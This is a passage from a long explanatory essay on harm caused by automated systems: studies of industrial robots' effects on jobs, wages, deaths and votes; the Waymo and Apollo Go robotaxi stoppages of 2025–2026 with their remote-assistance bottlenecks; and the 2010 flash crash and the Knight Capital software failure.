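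Dauth and colleagues also tracked individual workers. People who already worked in manufacturing were no more likely to lose their jobs if their industry adopted robots. They tended to stay with their employer, and many moved to a different occupation in the same workplace. The lost jobs were ones that firms would otherwise have offered to young people starting their careers. This is gentler than laying workers off, but young people still miss out on those jobs, and redundancy figures don't count them. Workers' share of total income also fell in the more exposed areas.

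The same kind of machine therefore had quite different effects in the two countries, which matters for whether robots cause such harm "alone". There are several plausible reasons:

- German employees elect works councils, which have legal rights when a firm reorganises its work. Together with strong unions and protection against dismissal, they make it more attractive to retrain a welder than to lay him off.
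- Germany was short of middle-aged production workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that ageing countries adopt robots faster for this reason, and a robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody.
- Germany exports cars and also makes robots. Relative to its workforce, its robot-related exports were more than six times those of the US. Cheaper production could bring in foreign orders, and some of the money that firms spent on robots paid German wages.

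Two countries are far too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. Differences in method probably explain less of this contrast, because both teams compared local labour markets with different industries.

*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It found that robots raised productivity and wages and did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Comparing industries can understate the harm, however. If a car plant automates and its former workers stop eating out, local waiters may lose their jobs too. The comparison counts the jobs lost at the plant, but restaurants are part of the benchmark, so losses there make the robots look less harmful than they were. A comparison between towns counts both losses but misses the benefit to buyers in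 other towns, who now pay less for a car.

Evidence from China looks more like the American results. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2022), Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang used surveys that followed Chinese households over time. They found lower employment and hourly earnings among workers more exposed to robots, especially the less educated. The more exposed workers were also more likely to take technical training or retire early.

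### Inequality, deaths and votes

An average wage loss of 0.42% does not show which workers bear it. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age and other characteristics. They attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative wages among groups that specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

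This effect is much bigger than the one in their 2020 study, but it covers other specialised machinery and software as well as robots, over a longer period. It is also an effect on relative wages, so it doesn't mean that automation halved anyone's pay. The broader category is just as relevant to the claim about machines without consciousness, since a payroll program is no more conscious than a welding robot.

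Job losses can damage health as well. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) used a similar measure of exposure to study deaths in the US between 1993 and 2007. It linked one more robot per thousand workers to about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about four per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdoses and suicides were among the causes. As with the employment study, anything else that happened to car towns could affect the estimate. The paper also found signs that the effect was weaker where the social safety net was more generous, so some of these deaths may have been avoidable even with the same number of robots.

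There is also evidence that robots affect politics. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They found that people whose background made them more vulnerable to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Whether this counts as damage depends on one's politics, but it shows that automation can have consequences well beyond the labour market.

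### Robots since these studies

There are now far more robots than when most of this research was done by economists looking back at the 1990s and 2000s.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that a record 5 million robots operated in factories worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year, after factories installed more than 600,000 new ones. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, according to *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026), a report on the same data in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The US installed 38,400 and Germany 24,800. Installations in the European Union fell by 11%, according to Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026). The IFR expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

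Multiplying 5 million robots by 3.3 jobs lost per robot would not give a reliable total, because the 3.3 estimate comes from the US before 2008 and most of the new robots are in China. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn that the effect on jobs may change once robots become widespread.

The more aggressive of the two Boston Consulting Group scenarios in their paper almost certainly did not happen in the US. In that scenario, the US would have gained 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025, which would have lowered the share of people in work by about 1 percentage point. By the paper's own conversion, that is roughly 630,000 robots. Ten years of installations at the 2025 rate would add only 384,000, before subtracting the old robots that firms scrapped.

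Robot density figures depend on which workers are counted. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) usually reports robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, while Acemoglu and Restrepo count robots per thousand workers of all kinds. The latest world average is 152 per 10,000, and Germany's figure is 469 (IFR, 2026). Older IFR data gave 470 for China, but a June 2026 IFR release gives 166. The figure probably fell because the IFR now divides by a larger number of workers, since its *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* bases China's figure on employment data from the national economic census.

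Robots are also moving into work outside factories. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a review in *Science Robotics*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) point out that industrial robots affect only the roughly 7.5% of workers who are in manufacturing. Robots that can walk, handle objects and deal with people could eventually compete for service jobs, which employ about 80% of the workforce in some rich countries. Ride-hail drivers already fear such competition from robotaxis. The researchers suggest that robots could progress from walking to social skills in 10 to 15 years, which would give people much less time to adjust than earlier waves of automation did.

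That is a forecast about machines that do not yet work well enough. Walking robots on sale in 2025 ran for 90 minutes to 6 hours on a battery and mostly did jobs such as inspection and delivery. They are also a weaker example than welding robots of machines that just follow their programming, because many learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. The review repeats a well-known estimate that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation, but Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such estimates ignore how other sectors and occupations respond. Studies of generative AI and jobs mostly concern office work and learned behaviour, so they provide little evidence about factory robots.

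### Who buys the robots and who gains

A manager decides to buy a robot, and a specialist firm installs and programs it. Services like these make up about two-thirds of the cost. But a single manager may have limited choice, because a plant that doesn't automate when its competitors do may lose its customers and then its workers. Decisions about how firms treat the workers they no longer need, and about what governments encourage, are more often the ones that could have greatly reduced the harm.

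Some governments encourage robots directly. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Others encourage robots through tax, perhaps without meaning to. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that, after the 2017 tax reform, the US taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. A robot that is slightly worse value than a worker before tax can therefore be cheaper after it. Such robots bring the smallest savings, which makes them the worst for workers according to the task model.

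One response is to tax robots. Bill Gates suggested this in 2017. That year South Korea moved to reduce a tax break for firms that invest in automation, and newspapers called this the first robot tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), argue that a tax makes sense while today's routine workers, who can no longer easily change occupation, are still working. Once those workers retire, the best rate in the model is zero, because younger people can choose other careers.

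The usual objection to a robot tax is that it discourages investment that makes a country richer. It would also be hard to define what to tax. If the law covered only reprogrammable machines, a firm could avoid the tax by buying a single-purpose machine that replaces just as many people. Ending the tax advantage for all equipment would avoid that problem, but it would raise the cost of useful machines that displace nobody.

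Governments can instead share out the gains from robots without restricting their use. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, one more robot per thousand workers raises income from capital by 1.87% and lowers wages by 0.42%. These percentages apply to different totals, so they don't show whether owners gain more than workers lose. A laid-off welder who owns no shares benefits little from the robots beyond slightly cheaper goods. Retraining, unemployment benefits and wage bargaining would all give workers more of the gains. The *Science Robotics* review mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, as another way to redistribute the wealth that robots generate.

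The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote the review's section on ethics, argues that the public would demand a say if a politician announced a plan to change society radically, yet engineers and the people who fund them can make these decisions without public permission. He told SMBtech, in *Monash Researcher Warns Ethical Frameworks For Legged Robots Are Not Keeping Pace*, that a small, unrepresentative group should not reshape communities without a mandate from those communities.

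The comparison fits a company that sets out to replace care workers with humanoid robots better than it fits a car-parts maker that buys ten welding arms. The parts maker has no plan for society, though by the local estimate its ten robots would eliminate about 60 jobs in its area. The 120,000 robots that arrived in the US between 1993 and 2007 came from many such purchases, and no buyer had to consider their combined effect.

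## Robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi fleet can cause trouble much faster than factory robots, because one company runs all the cars on the same software. Hundreds of cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stalled in San Francisco during one afternoon and evening in December 2025. More than 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan one night in March 2026.

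### What people programmed and what the cars learned

Today's robotaxis combine learned behaviour with pre-programmed rules. Developers train them on driving data to recognise traffic cones, pedestrians and other vehicles, and to predict where the pedestrians and vehicles will go. Developers also write rules, such as what to do at a traffic light without power or when to contact a human. The split would be hard to quantify because most manoeuvres use both. For example, a car has to recognise that a traffic light has no power before it can apply the rule for that situation.

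The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars meeting situations that they have "no script to handle". That is a fair description of the hand-written part of the software, but the learned part is supposed to handle such situations without a script, and it sometimes handles them badly.

The San Francisco stoppages depended heavily on written rules. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the blackout, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. But a car that is uncertain may also send a "confirmation check" to a remote assistant, a staff member who helps it from elsewhere, before it goes ahead. Training may well determine when a car is uncertain enough to send a check, but people decided that it should send one and wait for an answer.

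### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Traffic lights went dark on major roads. The times in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to a state regulator, show how the day went:

| Time | Event |
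|---|---|
| 2:18 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation. The first crew finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it so that more engines can get through. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for an address near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders and ask the company to move the car. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocks one of the later crews. |
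| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called about the Grant Avenue car is still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again to ask when someone will move the car in front of the ambulance. |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Waymo's cars seem to have handled most dark traffic signals well. The company says they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

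According to Waymo figures quoted by SFMTA, 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 pm, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it was probably counting stoppages rather than cars. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The other 4% is about 64 stoppages, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand.

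SFMTA found 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 held up public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports. Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

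At a conference held by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo's representative would not say how many cars had stalled or when. He cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company later released the three figures that SFMTA quotes. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

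### How asking a person became the bottleneck

Without the staffing figures, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how overloaded its remote assistants were, but an invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail.

Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. Hardly any car has to wait. During a blackout the cars send 24 a minute, so the backlog grows by 4 every minute:

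backlog after t minutes = (24 − 20) × t

After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that stops now will wait 120 ÷ 20 = 6 minutes for an answer. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting and the wait is 12 minutes. Requests exceeded capacity by only 20%, yet a car that would have paused for a few seconds now blocks its lane for minutes. If requests then fall to 16 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the queue.

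(A real backlog would level off at some point, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. By then much of the fleet would be standing still.)

The delay therefore came from the human checks. A person driving through the same junction would have stopped, looked and gone in turn without asking anyone. Waymo says it introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. They were presumably reasonable for a small fleet. They became a problem because the company kept them as the fleet grew and had too few staff to respond when hundreds of cars met dark signals at once.

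Consulting people is not enough to make a machine safe. A check takes time, and a car waiting for one in a traffic lane is not in a safe place. Waymo may still have been right to have the checks. Their value depends on how often staff stopped a car from doing something dangerous, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

### A fleet managed as separate cars

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may have to free particular cars before others to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

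Suppose five cars are stuck behind a sixth, and the sixth was the last to ask for help. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they will tell the five blocked cars to go ahead before they help the one blocking them. Smith suspects that companies across the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He thinks this could cause spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would explain. He labelled this as speculation, but Waymo's later statement about a backlog is consistent with it.

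Smith also questions whether such cars are as autonomous as companies claim. On the usual industry scale, a level 4 car needs no human to take over. If it cannot continue, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped somewhere reasonably safe. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as this condition. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, at which a person must be ready to step in.

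He is also concerned about emergency planning. He and Matt Wansley had called for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, blocked roads, and a population that depends on driverless cars. A federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass" emergency plans in late 2024, a year before the blackout.

Six months before the substation fire, Waymo also had a more specific warning that its hotline might fail in an emergency. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

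### Waymo's reply and its changes

Waymo argues that the blackout was the main cause of the gridlock, because so many traffic lights failed and police had to direct traffic. It points out that the city told residents to stay home.

This is largely fair for the city's traffic as a whole. SFMTA accepts that the effects of the outage are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars, and says that the large majority of emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. But it doesn't excuse the car in front of the ambulance. Although gridlock would have slowed the ambulance anyway, it would have been much easier to ask a human driver to move.

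*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo took full responsibility at the March hearing for the "communication gaps" that evening. The company also said it had changed its software so that it can inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, which lets the cars cross dark junctions without contacting remote staff. It has also given hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

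With the main software change, people make one decision for the whole fleet instead of answering each car separately. This should remove most of the queue. However, a mistaken message to the fleet would reach every car at once and could make them all fail in the same way, a risk that separate answers did not create.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Just before 9 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive calls about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the middle of the road. More than 100 stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to a preliminary police finding reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out.

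The emergency arrangements failed too. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*, a Hong Kong news report, describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours in a stopped car on an elevated road. The SOS button brought no help, and the back-seat phone kept disconnecting. The car eventually drove itself to the hard shoulder, but he could not leave safely until police and company staff arrived around 11 pm.

Police said that nobody was hurt. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), says that several cars ran into the robotaxis from behind. Both could be true, since rear-end collisions don't always injure people.

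The commentary claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" instruction to stop where they were. If so, the cars blocked several main roads by doing what their developers had programmed them to do when they lost their connection. Smith had raised a similar possibility after San Francisco, when he asked what Waymo's cars would do if a power cut also took down wireless communications.

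No official finding confirms this explanation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The size of the fleet also raises some doubt. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it at more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. If a total loss of the cloud connection stopped every car it reached, it should have stopped far more than 100, unless most of the fleet was off the road that evening. The fault may have affected only some connections, or been something else. Wuhan is therefore good evidence that many robotaxis can fail together, but weaker evidence that the cars stopped because they were designed to.

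The authorities responded much more strongly than the length of the outage would suggest. Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators stopped issuing new licences nationwide and told local governments to review safety. No company, even one uninvolved in the failure, could add robotaxis or expand to a new city. The review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits.

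China has also drafted a mandatory national standard for automated driving. The version completed in June would require cars to respond safely using their onboard systems if the connection becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. This would rule out designs that rely entirely on remote staff to resolve problems.

Robotaxis took much longer to return in Wuhan. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could order rides again in three districts. But in late November, local officials were still describing road tests in one of those districts as preparation for a phased return of commercial service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). An outage of a few hours had disrupted the service for months. The disruption probably caused little hardship, because Wuhan still had taxis with human drivers. In a city that had replaced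 most of its taxi drivers, the suspension might have done more harm than the original stoppage.

### Fireworks on 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens stalled in the traffic. Crews had to tow several that ran out of battery, and another caught fire after driving over a lit firework. The cars trapped shuttles taking thousands of people home, according to *San Francisco AV Regulations* (News Anyway, 2026).

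The change Waymo had made after the blackout would have done little to help on 4 July. It was for handling dark signals, and this time a large crowd had brought traffic to a standstill. A human driver would have got stuck too, but could have noticed the battery running low and pulled over or turned for home.

### Fewer crashes, but failures that come together

Robotaxi companies say their cars are much safer than human drivers. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about 10 times as good as human drivers' (Gasgoo, 2026, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*).

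These are the companies' own claims, and the results depend on which human drivers, roads and kinds of crash they use for comparison. Waymo's claim implies that its cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100. That would matter a great deal even if it were only roughly right. Many people would accept an occasional traffic jam for that reduction, and so would I if the choice were that simple.

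However, crash rates leave out most of what went wrong in these cases. If a car holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes and the patient gets worse, no crash statistic will include it. Averages also don't show whether failures happen at the same time. Human drivers make mistakes at different times and places, so emergency services can usually deal with them one by one. Cars that share software and a support centre can all need help on the same evening, probably when emergency services are already busy.

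SFMTA therefore worries most about a larger fleet in a larger disaster. It mentions the 1906 earthquake, after which fires destroyed much of San Francisco, and warns that stalled robotaxis could block evacuation routes. So far the stoppages have been disruptive but short, and by most measures they do not amount to a large social imbalance. If the city had 8,000 robotaxis and no more remote staff than it has now, the same rule could do much more damage.

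### What regulators have done since

San Francisco asked the CPUC to make emergency planning a priority. It wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and test them in exercises. Companies would also have to tell local authorities the number, location, and length of stoppages. The requirements would grow with the fleet, which would avoid the mistake Waymo made with its confirmation checks.

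In late July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie was still asking California to require such preparation. Under his proposal, companies would have to show before deploying on a large scale that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and withstand surges in traffic. Earlier that month, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had written to the main developers about driverless cars that entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

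California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, took firmer action over a different problem when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The department called the repeated incursions into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

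This problem seems more likely than the blackout problem to come from learned behaviour. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Cars learn to recognise a row of cones, so there may be no single rule to correct. The November incidents happened even though Waymo had made corrections after similar ones in May. The California DMV will lift the freeway restriction only once Waymo shows its latest corrections work.

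On 18 November, a day after the freeway ban became public, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco again. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that this time Waymo's cars had blocked flooded intersections.

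## Automated trading: the crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital

Trading software can do more damage by continuing to run than by stopping, unlike the robotaxis that blocked roads in San Francisco and Wuhan when they stopped. The damage can happen within minutes because much of the software's trading is with other software that reacts just as fast. US regulators investigated two cases in detail. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in updating its software.

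A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash, tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. A market has liquidity if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. High-frequency traders are firms whose software buys and sells very quickly and rarely holds a large position for long.

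### A program that ignored the price

On the afternoon of 6 May, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Selling the contracts would offset some of the losses on its large share portfolio if the market fell further. The official report does not name the company. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), news outlets widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

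The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Anyone who knew that volume could have predicted roughly how many contracts the program would offer next, even if the price was collapsing. The company could instead have asked a broker to arrange the sale or entered the orders by hand.

Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, reconstructed the afternoon in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The two commissions took no position on their staff's findings. The summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives this sequence, in New York time:

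| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | The Dow Jones share index is already down about 2.5%, amid worries about European debt. Standing offers to buy E-Minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders probably buy the first batch. |
| 2:41–2:44 pm | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated. The E-Mini falls about 3% in four minutes. |
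| 2:45:13–2:45:27 pm | The E-Mini falls another 1.7%. Offers to buy are down to about $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 pm | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:00 pm | Most individual shares are back at normal prices. |

The E-Mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points during the day and closed 348 points down.

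The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast. Traders were unusually nervous that day, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the company clearly had another way to sell, and a program with a price limit would have stopped selling once the price fell far enough.

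### How selling led to more selling

Selling more when the market is busy makes some sense because there are usually plenty of buyers, but volume can also be high because the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly among traders who don't want to keep them. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect.

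Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If traders then start passing contracts among themselves and volume rises to 40,000, the program sells 3,600 in the next minute. It sells four times as fast even though the price is falling and nobody new wants to buy. Its sales give the traders more contracts to pass around, which raises volume again.

A little algebra shows how much this feedback loop depends on the other traders. Suppose 10,000 contracts a minute change hands for reasons unrelated to the program, and each contract it sells changes hands k times before somebody keeps it. Then

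volume next minute = 10,000 + 0.09 × k × volume this minute

If the first buyer keeps every contract, k is 1 and volume settles at about 11,000. If k is 5, it settles at about 18,200. If k is above 11.1 (1 ÷ 0.09), volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell or something else interrupts the loop. The 9% rule would therefore have been fairly harmless in a market where buyers kept what they bought.

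(Two pricing programs can drive each other's prices upward through a similar loop.)

Another fixed rule caused the interruption on 6 May. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, had software that paused trading for five seconds if waiting orders were about to push the price too far. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives the limit for the E-Mini as 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place until an auction set a new starting price.

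The exchange's software, which was no more conscious than the program that was selling, paused trading for five seconds. That was too short for most people to work out what was going on, but long enough for some selling pressure to ease and for more offers to buy to arrive. The price might have turned soon anyway, so a single episode can't prove that the pause ended the crash, but the timing suggests it did.

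### Shares that sold for a penny

The selling had already spread from futures to shares, because some firms were buying the falling E-Mini while selling the shares in the index, or funds that track it, to profit from the difference in price. This kind of trading is normally useful because it keeps prices in the two markets in line.

Many firms that usually stand ready to buy shares had software that paused trading when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could check for bad data and decide how much risk to take. These pauses were sensible for each firm, but together they removed many buyers at once. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could follow only some of the shares.

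Sell orders kept arriving. Many were stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share falls to a certain price. Investors use them to limit losses, but if thousands do so, a fall in the price triggers sales that push it down further. When no serious quotes were left for a share, exchanges matched orders with "stub quotes", placeholders that firms posted at absurd prices because the rules required them to quote something. As a result, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

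Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, cancelled all of these trades. Trades at smaller price differences stood, so an investor who had sold at 50% below the 2:40 price did not get the shares back.

Only a small minority of people lost out. About 2 billion shares worth over $56 billion changed hands in those 20 minutes, more than 98% of them within 10% of their earlier price. The crash affected a huge market but was very short, and the recovery and cancelled trades reversed most of it. The remaining effect was a transfer of money from people who happened to sell at the wrong moment to people who happened to buy.

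The firms paused separately, which left the remaining sellers with hardly anyone to sell to. The exchange's pause had the opposite effect because it stopped all E-Mini trading at once, so nobody could sell while the buyers were away.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange and had an interest in defending its market, objected to the attention given to one customer. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the customer made less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. More than half of the customer's selling took place as the market rose.

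The official figures are consistent with this. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 pm, leaving about 40,000 for the next six minutes, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. If its selling alone had been enough to cause the fall, prices should not have recovered while it continued.

But the program's share of total sales understates its importance, because that total counts a contract each time high-frequency traders passed it back and forth. Investors who were selling to reduce their holdings, rather than to buy back minutes later, sold a little over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, and the program accounted for more than 40% of that. Investors on the other side bought only about 50,000, too few to absorb the selling.

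High-frequency traders are another possible cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before it, using records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May, and their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. The relationship between price changes and these accounts' buying and selling stayed the same during the crash, but it changed for slower market makers.

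The fastest firms traded as they did every day, which included selling anything they had bought before it became a large risk. That works well when a few hundred sellers arrive slightly earlier than a few hundred buyers, but on 6 May the gap between sellers and buyers was about 30,000 contracts. The researchers added in LSE Business Review that these firms, unlike traditional market makers, tend to buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

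Their work and the official report are not independent, however. The report drew partly on an early version of their analysis, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The data firm Nanex argued that the mutual fund company never placed orders that would execute immediately. If so, the program was waiting for buyers, not forcing the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the company's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

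Alleged manipulation by a human trader became part of the dispute in 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Large sell orders can make the price seem about to fall, so that others sell for less. Sarao had used a program to keep his orders close enough to the market price to be noticed but too far away to execute. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

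Sarao's program ran for more than two hours on 6 May and may have helped to scare off buyers. But according to prosecutors, he switched it off about five minutes before the low, so its orders were gone during the steepest part of the fall. His plea establishes that he deceived other traders, not that he caused the crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and the Sarao case gives little reason to disagree with him.

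### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital's failure did not involve a feedback loop. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software took orders from customers, divided them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

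In 2003 Knight stopped using a piece of code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

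When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept buying after it had filled an order. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time, the counter would have stopped it after ten purchases.

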